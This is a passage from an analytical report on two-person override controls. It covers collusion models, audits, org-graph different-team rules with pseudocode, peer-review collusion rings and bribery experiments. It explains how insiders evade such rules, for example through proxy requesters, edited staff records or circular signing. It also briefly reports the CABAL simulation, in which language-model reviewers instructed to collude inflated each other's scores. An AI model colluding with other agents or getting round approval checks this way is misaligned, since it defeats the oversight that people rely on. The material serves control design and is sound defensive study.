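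Between equals, the usual currency may be favours. Suppose that two colleagues take turns needing a bad override. Signing costs the signer c, which includes the risk of punishment and any unease about doing it. Receiving a signature later is worth b. Let δ be the discounted probability that the relationship lasts until the other person returns the favour. If refusing would end the arrangement, signing now pays when

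δb ≥ c.

The same condition holds if they expect to keep trading indefinitely. The person signing today loses c, gains b next time, loses c again the time after, and so on, with each step discounted by another factor of δ. The total is (δb − c)/(1 − δ²), which is negative only when δb is less than c.

In an invented example, a signer loses 2 by giving a signature and gains 5 by receiving one, so trading signatures is worthwhile only if δ, the fraction of a returned favour's value that remains after allowing for the wait, is at least 0.4. If there is a 5 per cent chance each month that one of the two changes jobs, and neither otherwise minds waiting, δ is about 0.74 for a favour returned after six months but just under 0.4 for one returned after 18 months. Frequent overrides and stable teams therefore make it easier to trade signatures, while moving people between teams makes it harder.

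The formula assumes that the two signers approve each other's overrides. Under static separation the second signer never requests overrides, so the requester has to return the favour in another way, such as by covering a weekend shift or supporting a promotion. The approval records would then show one colleague repeatedly approving the other's requests, but not the favours given in return.

Two busy colleagues can also get used to approving each other's requests without reading them. This is not collusion in the sense used here, because neither intends to let through anything dangerous. But a dishonest colleague can exploit the habit without revealing anything to the other signer.

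### When the inspector makes a side deal

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) analyses a three-level organisation in which an agent does the work, a supervisor observes the agent, and a principal relies on the supervisor's report. In the main example, a worker makes parts, some of which are faulty. The owner cannot judge their quality in time, so a production engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faults. In a two-person override, the requester corresponds to the worker and the second signer to the engineer.

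If the owner can observe every payment between the engineer and the worker, the owner can get honest reports cheaply. The owner pays the engineer a fixed wage, so the engineer gains nothing by lying, and pays the worker less when the engineer reports more faults. Many organisations likewise pay their signers a salary that does not depend on what they approve.

Hidden payments undo this arrangement. If a bad report would cost the worker 100, the worker would pay the engineer almost that much for a good one, and an engineer on a fixed wage would gain by accepting. The owner could instead pay the engineer a bonus of 100 for each bad report. The two would then receive the same total whatever the engineer reported, so they would gain nothing by lying. But their total would also be the same whether the worker was careful or careless, so if they had agreed beforehand to pool their pay, the worker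 would have no reason to be careful. In Tirole's example, hidden payments make the engineer useless, and the owner would do better not to hire one.

He does not generalise from this extreme case. If the owner eventually sees a result related to quality, the engineer's pay can depend on it, which gives the engineer a reason to insist on good work. The company could similarly hold both signers responsible if a release later fails. But releases also fail through bad luck, and a signer who shares the blame for a failure but gets no credit for a success will refuse some overrides that the company would want approved.

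Tirole expects most hidden transfers not to involve money, which fits the trade in favours. As evidence that such coalitions exist, he cites the French sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a Paris accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found that foremen usually sided with their workers and that managers struggled to learn from them what was happening in the workshops. Some controllers falsified information so that the group they monitored would achieve acceptable results. These findings suggest that inspectors can side with the people they inspect without receiving a bribe, but they come from a few French organisations several decades ago and do not show how common the problem is among people who sign overrides.

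The model implies that long working relationships have a drawback, because they help people enforce side deals. Tirole sees this as one reason organisations use consultants and some states move civil servants between posts. The model also implies that organisations exposed to side deals come to rely on impersonal rules and give people in the middle less discretion than their knowledge would justify. An organisation that followed this logic might forbid overrides of certain blocks, however many people sign.

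The worker and engineer in the main example can make their deal after the inspection, when they know what there is to hide, but colleagues who pre-arrange an override agree beforehand. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend the model to this case. They consider both the usual deal to misreport a finding and one in which the agent pays the supervisor not to monitor at all. They find that the principal can disregard the second kind when supervision takes little effort and is likely to produce information. One plausible reason is that a supervisor who can check something easily saves little by not checking. A signer gains little from being excused from a ten-minute release review, but both colleagues gain from skipping one that takes two days.

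Others may also be unable to verify the signer's opinion. An engineer can keep a faulty part as evidence, but a signer who calls a release safe offers only a judgement, so others can't tell an honest mistake from a lie. *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information* (Angelucci and Russo, 2012) studies supervision under these conditions and allows for side deals made both before and after the person being supervised acts. It would help the company to ask the signer for something others can check later, such as the results of a specified test. An accomplice could still approve the release but would have to fake the test or leave evidence of having ignored it.

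### Audits and rewards for reporting

A side deal is worthwhile only if the expected gain exceeds the expected punishment. In the following invented example, a bad override gives each of two signers a benefit of 20. If the company discovers the agreement, each loses the benefit and suffers a penalty of 100. With a probability of discovery a, each signer expects

20(1 − a) − 100a = 20 − 120a.

This is positive when a is below one in six, or about 17 per cent. At 10 per cent, each signer still expects to gain 8, so the company would have to audit more or punish more severely to make the agreement unprofitable.

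The probability of discovery, a, depends on both the share of overrides the company audits and how often auditors recognise a pre-arranged one. If they examine half the overrides and recognise one in five of the pre-arranged ones they see, a is only 10 per cent. An auditor who only rereads the approval record faces the same problem as the software. To find out more, the auditor has to test the release, interview the signers separately or look into what they gained.

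Rewards for reporting can get information from the conspirators themselves. Suppose that either signer can report the agreement, give up the benefit and avoid punishment. If the company catches 10 per cent of agreements, amnesty alone gives a signer who trusts the other no reason to report, because silence is worth 8 and reporting is worth nothing. A reward of more than 8 makes reporting worth more than silence. If the company catches only 5 per cent, the reward has to exceed 14, so better audits reduce the reward needed.

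Doubt about the other person can have the same effect as a reward. Suppose that only the first to report receives amnesty, and let x be the probability that the other signer reports. Staying silent is worth 8(1 − x) − 100x. Reporting is worth −50x if each has an equal chance of being first when both report. With these numbers, reporting is better once x exceeds about 14 per cent. The agreement can collapse even though neither signer wants to end it, because each fears that the other will report.

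Competition authorities use this mechanism against cartels. Idowu and colleagues describe how the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion in 2016 for coordinating prices. One member, MAN, had revealed the cartel and received full immunity, which saved it about €1.2 billion. They also cite evidence from US financial regulation that paying informants a share of the fines can substantially increase the number of useful tips.

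An employee who reports a teammate may have to work with the rest of the team the next morning, whereas a cartel member may be ready to lose its partners. This makes reporting harder for the employee, so the company may need to offer a larger reward, a confidential channel or a transfer. Two colleagues could also abuse the reward by staging a bad request, having one of them report it and sharing the money. To discourage this, the company could pay only for evidence of an actual agreement and make the other party's penalty larger than the reward, but then it could not also promise amnesty to everyone involved.

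Secrecy can make it harder for conspirators to enforce their agreement. Idowu and colleagues note that antitrust practitioners often recommend sealed bids for auctions at risk of collusion, because a cartel member can undercut the agreed price without the others noticing at once. The company could similarly send a request to several possible signers and not reveal who refused. A colleague who had promised to sign could then back out without the requester knowing. This works only if enough people are asked that the requester can't tell who refused, and only if one person's approval does not outweigh another's refusal.

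### The case for a second signature

The second signature still has some value, because without it a dishonest employee could release blocked software alone. Defenders of the distinct-signer rule can fairly argue that most people who would abuse an override have no accomplice, and that having to find one will deter many of them.

The calculation for the team of 12 supports them once the requester risks being reported for asking. This example, again with invented figures, assumes that the requester does not know who is willing and asks the 11 teammates one by one. Each has a 5 per cent chance of agreeing, and each who refuses has a 20 per cent chance of reporting the approach. The requester, who would always succeed if one signature were enough, now finds an accomplice before anyone reports the attempt only about 20 per cent of the time. Someone reports it first about 75 per cent of the time,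 and everyone refuses without reporting it in the remaining 5 per cent.

A fraudster who needs an accomplice also has to share the gain. If the override in the earlier example is worth 40, someone acting alone keeps all of it and expects 40 − 140a, which is positive until the probability of discovery reaches about 29 per cent. Two people who share the 40 equally, and who each face the full penalty, are deterred at about 17 per cent. Requiring a second signature therefore lets the company deter the same fraud with less auditing.

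These benefits are smallest where colleagues already trust each other. A requester with an established partner does not have to ask 11 people and risk being reported. The requester may not have to split the gain either. If every team member receives a full bonus for shipping on time, bringing in a second signer does not reduce the requester's bonus.

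## How a different-team rule is defined, checked and evaded

A different-team rule is meant to exclude the pairs who can collude most easily. The software rejects a second signer who is too close to the requester in the org graph, a machine-readable record of who works in which team, who reports to whom and which budget each salary comes from. At the company, 330 of the 1,770 possible pairs of employees share a team, so the simplest version of the rule rejects about 19 per cent of pairs and accepts the other 1,440. Each requester can then choose among 48 colleagues instead of 59.

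### What counts as too close

Suppose two of the company's five teams report to one director, the other three report to another, and both directors report to the chief executive. Only the 60 team members, including the team managers, can sign. The company could apply any of four tests, alone or together.

| Test | Pairs it accepts | A close pair it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The signers are in different teams now | 1,440 | Two teams with one director and one target |
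| Their salaries come from different cost centres | Depends on the accounts | Daily teammates paid from different budgets |
| Their lowest shared manager is the chief executive | 864 | Old friends in different divisions |
| They have shared no team in the past year | At most 1,440 | People who work together daily but never formally shared a team |

The shared-manager test follows both signers' reporting lines upwards until they meet. If the rule requires the lines to meet only at the chief executive, each of the 24 people in the smaller division can pair only with the 36 in the larger one, which gives 24 × 36 = 864 pairs. The other 576 pairs that pass the team test fail this one because they share a director.

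The history test deals with transfers. When one person leaves a team of 12 for another team, that person can pair with any of the 11 former teammates and pass the current-team test the next morning, even though their friendships and debts haven't changed.

A program that applies all four tests can be short:

```
function may_sign(requester, signer, graph):
    if requester and signer are the same person: return NO
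    if graph lacks an up-to-date record of either: return NO
    if they shared a team today or in the past year: return NO
    if cost_centre(requester) = cost_centre(signer): return NO
    boss = lowest_shared_manager(requester, signer)
    if boss is missing or level(boss) < required_level: return NO
    return YES
```

Here a team manager has level 1, a director level 2 and the chief executive level 3, and the company sets the required level to 3. The function that finds the lowest shared manager must include each person in their own reporting line. Otherwise, if the company later allowed directors to sign, the program would start a director's line at the chief executive. For a director and an employee two levels below them, it would return the chief executive as the lowest shared manager and accept a boss and a subordinate as an independent pair.

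The program also refuses when a record is missing. Mercury's *Navigating approvals*, a guide to payment controls from a company that offers business banking, describes the opposite choice. Mercury can send a payment for approval to the lead of the department named in the payment's tag. A payment with no tag, or with a tag for a department that has no lead, skips that approval, although all other rules still apply. Payments can therefore go ahead when the records are incomplete, but anyone who can leave the tag blank can presumably avoid the department lead's approval.

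A company has to choose how far apart two signers should be, because the org chart doesn't determine it. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, faces the same choice in a scheme for AI agents and the resources they can reach. He measures the distance between two resources as 2 to the power −(2D + 1), where D is the depth of their lowest common ancestor in the organisation's tree. Applied to the company's staff, the formula gives 1/2 for people who meet at the chief executive, 1/8 for those who meet at a director and 1/32 for teammates. Any threshold above 1/8 and up to 1/2 would accept the same 864 pairs, so the formula makes the rule look more precise than it is. Parisel leaves the threshold to whoever owns the security policy and advises recording the value, the reason for it and the version of the data behind it. An auditor examining an old override would need the same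 information about the org graph.

### Close pairs that pass

Suppose two teams report to one director and share a target of shipping a product by Friday. A requester in one team and a signer in the other pass the team test, and they also pass the cost-centre test if each team has its own budget, yet both lose their bonus if the block stands. They fail the shared-manager test, but the same arrangement would pass it between two divisions whose directors had agreed on a joint target, because an org graph normally records reporting lines and not bonus plans.

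A test that requires signers to have different cost centres can pass two people on the same team. If a team of 12 has eight members on the product budget and four on a compliance project's budget, 32 of its 66 possible pairs (8 × 4) pass. The test can also reject two strangers only because their large department charges everyone to one account. It is most useful as a supplement to the team test, for instance when one budget holder decides the pay of people in several teams.

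Reporting lines may not form a tree. *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Workflow Satisfiability in the Presence of Seniority Constraints* (2012), a paper on rules that require one participant to be senior to another, notes that more complex hierarchies occur in practice. If an engineer reports to a team manager for pay and to a project lead for daily work, a program that follows only the pay line misses the project lead. A more cautious program follows every line and rejects a pair of signers if any line from one meets any line from the other too low in the hierarchy, but it also rejects more honest pairs, especially in organisations that run most of their work through projects.

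A developer whose code was blocked can also evade the rule by asking an unsuspecting colleague in another team to file the request as a favour. The developer's own teammate then signs it. The program compares the colleague with the teammate and finds them far enough apart. The company could prevent this by running the same check between the signer and everyone who wrote the change or owns the ticket. This would require reliable records of authorship, and the developer could still give the idea for the change to someone else.

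### From lists of people to maps of relationships

Before administrators compared people's positions in an org graph, they could list pairs who must not act together. Researchers working on role-based access control around 2000 called such people "conflicting users". At the company, a list of every pair of teammates would have 330 entries, and one transfer between full teams would require deleting 11 and adding 12. A short list is still useful for ties that staff records omit, such as marriages, if employees are willing to disclose them.

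Defining the rule by group makes long lists unnecessary. Crampton, Gutin and Yeo (2012), in *On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem*, describe an organisation as nested divisions, with individuals grouped into teams and teams into departments. A constraint can require people from different units at any level. People in different departments are also in different teams, so the organisation needs only the constraint at the highest level it cares about.

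When constraints refer only to one set of units, each unit can mathematically stand in for a single person. The company's 60 employees become five "people", one for each team, and the different-team rule becomes the distinct-signer rule applied to teams. It therefore has the same limitation, since it establishes that two teams are different but not that they are independent.

In the main method that Crampton and colleagues use to turn a management tree into levels, the members of a team first form a group without their manager, who joins them one level higher. A company that required signers from different groups at the lower level would therefore accept a manager and a direct report, the pair in which a refusal is hardest. The researchers' alternative method merges managers and staff in one step, which removes this problem but leaves fewer levels to choose from.

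Most of their practical examples are the opposite of a different-team rule. For instance, they suggest that the two people who sign and countersign for delivered goods should be different employees of the same department, probably because people in one department know what they ordered. It can be reasonable to require signers from the same department for their knowledge or from different teams for their independence, and an organisation may want both rules.

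Combining such constraints can unintentionally exclude people from tasks. In an example with ten employees, Crampton and colleagues require the people who raise and approve a purchase order to come from the same unit at one level and from different units at the level below. Together, the two constraints leave five of the ten employees unable to do either task, though neither constraint does so alone.

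The workflow satisfiability problem is to determine whether any assignment of people to steps meets all the constraints. In general it is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. But the difficulty depends mainly on the number of steps, and most workflows have few. An override with one requester and one further signer needs at most 59 comparisons. In longer processes, the check may have to run every time someone takes a step, because a choice that is valid now can leave nobody eligible for a later step. *On the Workflow Satisfiability Problem with Class-Independent Constraints* (Crampton, Gagarin and colleagues, 2015) presents an algorithm for constraints on teams and departments that clearly outperformed a general-purpose solver on many hard cases.

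UVA Finance, the finance office of the University of Virginia, changed its expense approvals on 22 May to require two different approvers, and added cost-centre managers and others as alternates. But the system required everyone in the cost-centre role to approve, and once they had, they could not approve at other steps where they were also needed. The office had tested multiple scenarios beforehand, but it withdrew the change after about two weeks. Before trying again, it asked departments to make sure that different people held the different roles.

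Relationship-based access control extends the idea from groups to any recorded connection. Crampton and Sellwood (2018), in *Relationships, Paths and Principal Matching*, represent people, teams and resources as points in a graph, joined by labelled links. Each rule can specify a path that must connect a person to the thing they want to act on and a path that must not. For the company, the required path could run from the signer to a product they know, then to the request. The forbidden path could run from the signer to their team, then to another member of that team, then to the request that member filed. The same language can express "shares a director" or "worked on the same project" if the graph includes those links.

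### Free choice or a random draw

Even if the boundary between teams is well drawn, a requester can search for a willing signer among the outsiders. Suppose that each of the 48 outsiders would sign a bad override with a probability of 0.01, a fifth of the rate assumed for teammates. All the probabilities in this part are invented. The chance that at least one outsider would sign is 1 − 0.99⁴⁸, or 38 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for the 11 teammates alone. Without the rule, the requester could search both groups and would succeed about 65 per cent of the time. The rule therefore helps, but the large number of outsiders offsets much of the benefit of their being less willing to sign.

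If the system draws one outsider at random, the requester succeeds 1 per cent of the time. A requester who already has an accomplice in another team always succeeds when allowed to choose the signer, but has only a 1 in 48 chance of drawing that person. The same outsider has to stay assigned if the requester withdraws and refiles the request, for the reason given in the discussion of rotation. The system also has to redraw when the outsider is ill or busy, and each redraw gives the requester another chance. With three redraws, the success rate rises from 1 to about 4 per cent.

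These figures leave out the risk of being reported for asking, which the earlier example of the 11 teammates included. For a pool of any size, let each person approached agree with probability q and report the approach with probability s. The requester succeeds on the tenth attempt, for example, if nine people refuse quietly and the tenth agrees, which has a probability of (1 − q − s)⁹q. Adding up the probabilities for all n possible attempts gives

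q/(q + s) × (1 − (1 − q − s)ⁿ).

| People the requester can ask | q | s | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 teammates | 0.05 | 0.05 | 34% |
| 48 outsiders who behave like teammates | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 48 outsiders who are less willing | 0.01 | 0.05 | 16% |
| 48 outsiders who are less willing and report more | 0.01 | 0.30 | 3% |

If outsiders behave like teammates, a requester who must look outside the team is more likely to succeed than one who asks only teammates, because there are more outsiders to ask. The fall to 3 per cent comes from assuming that outsiders agree less often and report more often. Both assumptions are plausible, since an outsider has less to gain from the release and does not have to face the requester's team the next day. But an outsider who expects trouble from reporting may just refuse, in which case the third row describes the company better than the last row.

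Reporting also limits the advantage of a large pool. However many people can be asked, the chance of success cannot exceed q/(q + s), about 3 per cent in the last row. Without reports, it approaches 100 per cent as the pool grows. A company that cannot use random draws can therefore still reduce the risk of collusion considerably by making it easy and safe to report an improper request.

### Measured costs in peer review

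Large computer-science conferences have tried these ideas and measured some of the drawbacks. Many of their reviewers are also authors. Reviewers bid on the papers they would like to review, and software assigns papers by combining the bids with a score for how well each reviewer's expertise fits each paper. In a collusion ring, reviewers bid on each other's papers and give them high scores, which resembles requesters choosing their own signers.

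*Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* (2022) describes three constraints that the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) adopted against collusion rings in 2021. The software tried not to assign a paper to two past co-authors or to two people from the same region, and it tried to keep two people who had bid on each other's papers from reviewing them. The organisers made all three constraints "soft", so the software could break one if obeying it would make a match too much worse. With a penalty of 0.1, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the software would accept a match up to 0.1 worse to avoid breaking the constraint. They did this because strict constraints would have left some papers in narrow fields with poor reviewers or too few, and because qualified reviewers often bid on each other's papers without bad intent.

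For its 2026 conference, AAAI combined similar penalties with random assignment, using a method from *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026). The first phase covered 22,495 papers and 24,854 reviewers. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* that the new assignment kept 97.2 per cent of the best achievable match quality. Pairs of past co-authors assigned to the same paper fell from 1,028 under the old method to 158, and reciprocal pairs who had bid on each other's papers fell from 950 to none.

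The ban on reciprocal pairs accounted for very little of the loss in quality. In a separate test on one set of reviewers, Cui and colleagues removed the penalties one at a time. Removing the penalty on reciprocal pairs raised quality by 0.1 per cent and brought back 197 such pairs. Removing the co-author penalty left quality unchanged to three decimal places, while removing the reward for regional diversity raised it by 0.8 per cent.

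Choosing signers at random can produce less qualified signers. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that lets organisers cap the probability that any reviewer receives a particular paper, whatever the reviewer bids. On data reconstructed from a 2018 machine-learning conference, a cap of 50 per cent kept 90.8 per cent of the best possible match score. Drawing a single signer from m people with equal probability caps each person's chance at 1/m. If only three outsiders at the company understand the product and one is an accomplice, a draw among those three picks the accomplice one time in three. A draw among all 48 outsiders will usually pick someone who doesn't know the product.

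The small losses at AAAI probably don't carry over to a company of 60, because AAAI had almost 25,000 reviewers and software can often find a nearly equal substitute in a pool that large. The figures also measure predicted fit, not the quality of the reviews. Many of the reciprocal pairs were innocent, so a fall in their number doesn't necessarily mean less collusion.

*Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) documents public posts in which reviewers look for strangers to trade bids and high scores with. These people have no shared employer or joint papers, so conflict-of-interest checks don't separate them. Two employees in distant teams who each need an occasional bad override could find each other the same way and pass every test on the org graph.

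In Xing and Brian's model, a one-time deal between self-interested strangers fails because writing the inflated review takes effort and carries risk, while the reward depends on a separate decision by the partner. The deal can last if the partners expect to meet again and can see who kept it, as when colleagues trade favours. They argue that random assignment weakens this enforcement, because an author whose partner doesn't get the paper can't tell whether the partner failed to bid or bid and lost. The company would lose that benefit if the approval screen showed which colleague the system had randomly chosen.

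Unrestricted bidding for papers can give a ring of colluding reviewers a large advantage. *CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated a conference with 100 invented papers and 140 reviewers played by a language model, first with honest instructions and then with some reviewers told to collude. Collusive bidding more than doubled the colluders' access to the papers they wanted, and they scored those papers about two points higher on a ten-point scale than honest reviewers did. The simulated software gave bids far more weight than expertise, which favoured the ring. Because the reviewers colluded on instruction, the experiment indicates how much a ring could gain but doesn't measure how common rings are.

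Collusion rings are hard to detect after the fact. In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings from Paper Bidding*, Jecmen tested existing fraud detectors on two realistic sets of bids. When ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, no detector's output overlapped with the real ring by more than 31 per cent. In one dataset, colluders who escaped detection could be assigned up to 30 per cent of each other's papers to review. These results support preventing suspicious pairings in advance, at least when bids are the only evidence.

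In August 2026, AAAI (2026) told its members that it had received reports, with supporting evidence, of bidding pacts arranged outside the conference system. For its 2027 conference, it announced a strict ban on reciprocal reviewing that results from mutual bids, which applies in the main assignment runs. It will also penalise reciprocal pairs that arise without mutual bids, and audit the scores in any pairs that remain, including those created later when organisers bring in emergency reviewers.

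The company could copy this arrangement by rejecting a signer if the requester has approved one of that signer's own overrides in the past 90 days. The check needs a record of past decisions. Crampton and Sellwood (2018) keep one in *Caching and Auditing in the RPPM Model* by adding a link to the relationship graph after each decision. Three people can still evade the check if the first signs for the second, the second for the third and the third for the first. Xing and Brian make the same objection to bans on reciprocal reviewing.

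### Records that lag or lie

All these checks depend on the org graph being correct when they run. Suppose staff records update at the end of each month and an employee changes teams on the 2nd. For about four weeks, the program accepts that employee and any of 12 new teammates as signers from different teams. Stored results can cause the same error even when the records are current. To save time, Crampton and Sellwood let their system store which rules apply to a person and a resource, but a change to the graph can make the stored answer wrong. The simplest remedy is to delete all stored answers after every change, and with only 60 people, the company could avoid storing any.

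A reorganisation can change the eligibility of hundreds of pairs at once. If the company splits a team of 12 into two teams of six, 36 of its 66 pairs pass the current-team test, even though their friendships haven't changed. If it merges two teams of 12, 144 acceptable pairs become unacceptable, some of them perhaps halfway through an override. The history test handles the split, since former teammates remain ineligible for a year. After a merger, the company has to decide whether the old or the new chart applies to requests already under way. At the University of Virginia, expense reports stayed in the process under which employees had submitted them. For overrides, it would be safer to apply the new chart at signing and ask for another signer if the pair no longer passes.

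Anyone who can edit the org graph can make a forbidden pair of signers acceptable. Crampton and Sellwood require updates to be controlled so that the graph stays well formed, meaning that each link joins the right kinds of things. But a false entry that places an engineer in the risk department is also well formed. The company therefore needs to treat some staff-record changes as changes to the approval system and have a second person approve them. Mercury has an optional setting that requires two administrators to approve changes to approval rules, but it doesn't help if someone leaves the rule unchanged and edits the staff data it reads.

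Many people have legitimate reasons to edit staff records, including managers who file transfers and personnel staff who correct mistakes, so requiring two signatures for each edit could be more trouble than it is worth. A delay may be enough. The company could apply an edit immediately if it makes a pair of signers ineligible, but notify the security team and wait a week if it makes a pair eligible. The history test already has this effect for teams, because joining a team counts at once and leaving it counts only after a year. That test fails if an editor can backdate entries, so the company should also keep an unalterable copy of earlier versions.

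### Nights, and signers who cannot judge

Accurate records don't help if no acceptable pair is at work. Suppose the company chooses two of the 60 employees at random for night duty. They share a team almost one night in five (330 of the 1,770 possible pairs), and on those nights no override can pass a different-team rule. If they must also come from different divisions, about half of all nights have no valid pair. With three people on duty, all three share a team on about 3 per cent of nights. If each team instead covers a whole week, no night has a valid pair, however many members are on duty.

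The company can run the check when it draws up the rota instead of discovering the gap during an outage. It could then swap shifts or pay for another person on call. Another solution is to choose signers from offices in distant time zones, so that one of them is more likely to be awake. *The Insider-Threat Model*, an engineer's blog post about the trading firm Upside, describes a rule that approvers for the most valuable operations must not share an employer, work within 100 kilometres of each other or live within three hours' time difference. The post is an unverified personal account, and few companies could staff such a rule.

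When no valid pair is available, staff can either wait or use the emergency override. If night staff use the override every week, they can make the rule ineffective. In *The Insider-Threat Model*, more than three emergency approvals in a month triggered a review of whether the process needed redesigning. The number is arbitrary, but a limit of this kind helps distinguish a rare emergency from a rota that never had a valid pair. The company could also examine every override signed by a pair that the ordinary rule would have rejected, much as AAAI plans to audit reviews by emergency reviewers.

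A valid pair may also include someone who cannot tell whether the release is safe. The earlier table of overlapping errors gives a rough idea of how little an outsider can know and still be a better second signer than a teammate. If teammates' errors have a correlation of 0.5, an outsider whose errors are unrelated to the requester's is better if they approve fewer than 52.5 per cent of bad releases. If the correlation is only 0.1, the outsider must approve fewer than 14.5 per cent, which takes real knowledge of the product.

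An outsider's unfamiliarity with the code also causes problems when the requester is honest. A cautious outsider who refuses everything unfamiliar will block good releases as well as bad ones, and customers may wait days for a repair that any teammate would have recognised as safe. A friendly outsider may ask the requester to explain the code and then approve the release based on that explanation alone.

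The company can reduce the problem by giving the outsider something to verify that doesn't require expert knowledge, such as whether the customer named in the ticket really reported the fault. For the riskiest releases, it could also require approval from a knowledgeable teammate. Upside reportedly did something similar for code that touched its signing systems, requiring a member of the security team to review each change in addition to the usual engineering review. Adding the teammate would bring the company's signers to three, and a dishonest requester with a loyal teammate would still have to corrupt or deceive someone in another team.

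## Laboratory experiments on joint approval and collusion

Economists have run laboratory experiments, mostly with students playing for small sums, to measure how often a second person refuses a corrupt deal. In a typical bribery game, one participant plays a firm and can send money to another, who plays an official. If the official returns the favour, both profit, and people outside the deal lose more than the two gain. Some experimenters replace the single official with two who must agree, called the four-eyes principle, and compare how many corrupt deals go through. The firm resembles a requester and the officials resemble two signers, so the game is closest to the stricter two-person rule, under which the requester doesn't count as a signer.

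### Two officials instead of one

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, ran this comparison with 192 participants at the University of Munich. In each of ten rounds, a firm had 12 units of money, worth five euro cents each, and could send any number of them as a bribe, which the experimenter tripled. An official could turn the bribe down, keeping only the original amount while the rest went to the public, or accept all of it and then decide whether to do the firm a favour. The favour cost the official 4 units, earned the firm 16 and cost the public 24. The "public" was either four other participants or a donation to the charity Doctors without Borders. The same people stayed together throughout and earned an average of about €14.

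When two officials decided together, each first chose alone. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choices and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute. Any disagreement left after that counted as a refusal, so either official could veto the deal.

Corruption rose despite the veto. Lone officials completed 25 per cent of the possible corrupt deals, while pairs completed 47 per cent when each member received the full tripled bribe and 42 per cent when they had to split it. Splitting seems to have made the bribe less tempting, although the evidence for that difference is weak (p = 0.082). Firms may have expected this, since they offered an average of 4.2 units to pairs who split the bribe and 3.6 to pairs who did not.

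People in pairs were more willing to take part in a corrupt deal than people on their own. If each member of a pair had behaved like a lone official, pairs would have made corrupt deals about 6 per cent of the time (0.25²) if their decisions were independent, and 25 per cent if they were perfectly correlated. The actual rate was 47 per cent, which is more than correlation alone can explain.

Much of that willingness emerged after the first vote. When each official received the full bribe, both initially favoured the deal in 24 per cent of pairs, and the two disagreed in 32 per cent. If those first choices had been final, the pairs would have been about as corrupt as lone officials. But 73 per cent of the initial disagreements ended in a corrupt deal, compared with 53 per cent in pairs that split the bribe. The official who could have vetoed the deal usually agreed to it after seeing the other's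 choice or messages. The officials might have chosen differently at first if they had known there would be no second vote.

Schikora also classified the 132 statements in the messages. About 56 per cent contained arguments about how to earn more from the firm, while only 12 per cent mentioned the harm to others. Pairs also bargained better than lone officials. They were more likely to do the favour after a large bribe and somewhat less likely after a small one, which gave firms a reason to pay more.

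The company could protect an honest signer from this kind of persuasion by recording the signer's opinion before the requester can argue. That would not prevent a pre-arranged override.

### Whether the deciders can talk

Frank, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, compared individuals with groups of three, whose members could talk and had to agree. They too found that groups were more corrupt than individuals, both as the firm and as the official, in China and in Germany. The data file, *Converted data* (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015), covers 504 students at the University of Kassel and Nankai University.

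German women were an exception: they were less corrupt in groups than alone. *Gender Differences in Honesty* reports a related pattern in a die-rolling experiment, where pairs of women lied less than pairs that included a man. In China, however, mixed groups were more corrupt than all-male or all-female groups, so these results don't provide a general rule for choosing signers. They do suggest that the effect of adding a person depends on who is already in the group.

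Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, contrasts these findings with an experiment by Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch in which two people on the firm's side had to agree before bribing a single official, and could not talk to each other. Pairs paid fewer bribes than lone bribers over repeated rounds, but in a single round the second person made no difference. The results may differ from the earlier findings because the pairs could not communicate, or because they were offering bribes rather than taking them.

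To separate the two explanations, Horten kept two officials throughout and varied only whether they could chat. The 177 participants, mostly students at the University of Passau, played five rounds in groups of three that changed every round. The firm started with €6 and each official with €2. The firm could offer a bribe of €4, split equally between the officials. If both accepted, the firm ended the round with €12 and each official with €4. If either refused, everyone kept their starting amount. When chat was allowed, the officials could exchange messages for 30 seconds before deciding.

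| | Silent officials | Officials who could chat |
|---|---|---|
| Each official's rate of accepting an offered bribe | 50% | 52% |
| Both accepted | 25% | 41% |
| Both refused | 25% | 38% |
| Firms that offered a bribe | 67% | 54% |

The silent officials behaved as if they decided independently, since each accepted about half the time and both accepted about a quarter of the time. Chatting barely changed how often each official accepted, but it raised the correlation between the two decisions from zero to about 0.58. In most messages, officials said what they would do or asked what the other intended. They rarely mentioned honesty or the harm to society.

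This was a student's seminar project, and it has serious limits. Horten had no budget to pay the winnings, so participants got snacks and drinks instead. The only harm to society was that the experimenter tore up a blank sheet of paper for every completed deal. Firms also offered fewer bribes when the officials could chat, so completed deals rose only from 17 to 22 per cent of all possible ones, a difference small enough to be chance. The experiment had no version with a single official, so it cannot show that two officials who cannot chat are less corrupt than one.

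The combined evidence still suggests that conversation is a large part of the problem. Two officials who voted once and in silence behaved roughly as the theory of independent signers predicts, while officials who could confer did much worse. A company whose signers share an office cannot enforce the silence imposed in the laboratory.

### Lying in pairs

Under the company's own rule, the requester signs first and one colleague confirms. Weisel and Shalvi devised a die-rolling task with a similar sequence in *Corrupt Collaboration* (2015). The first player rolled a die in private and typed in the result. The second player saw that number, rolled another die in private and reported a result too. If the two reports matched, each player earned that number in euros, so a pair of sixes paid €6 each. Otherwise, neither earned anything.

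Each pair played 20 rounds. Honest players would match one time in six, but the 20 pairs in this version reported a match in 81.5 per cent of rounds. Another 36 participants, who rolled and reported both dice alone, claimed a match in 54.9 per cent of rounds. Weisel and Shalvi also tested pairs in which the first player's pay stayed the same and the second player's changed.

| What the second player earned | Matches reported |
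|---|---|
| The value of the match, like the first player | 81.5% |
| €6 for any match | 76.5% |
| €1 for any match | 61% |
| €1 whether or not the reports matched | 41.5% |
| Expected from honest pairs | 16.7% |

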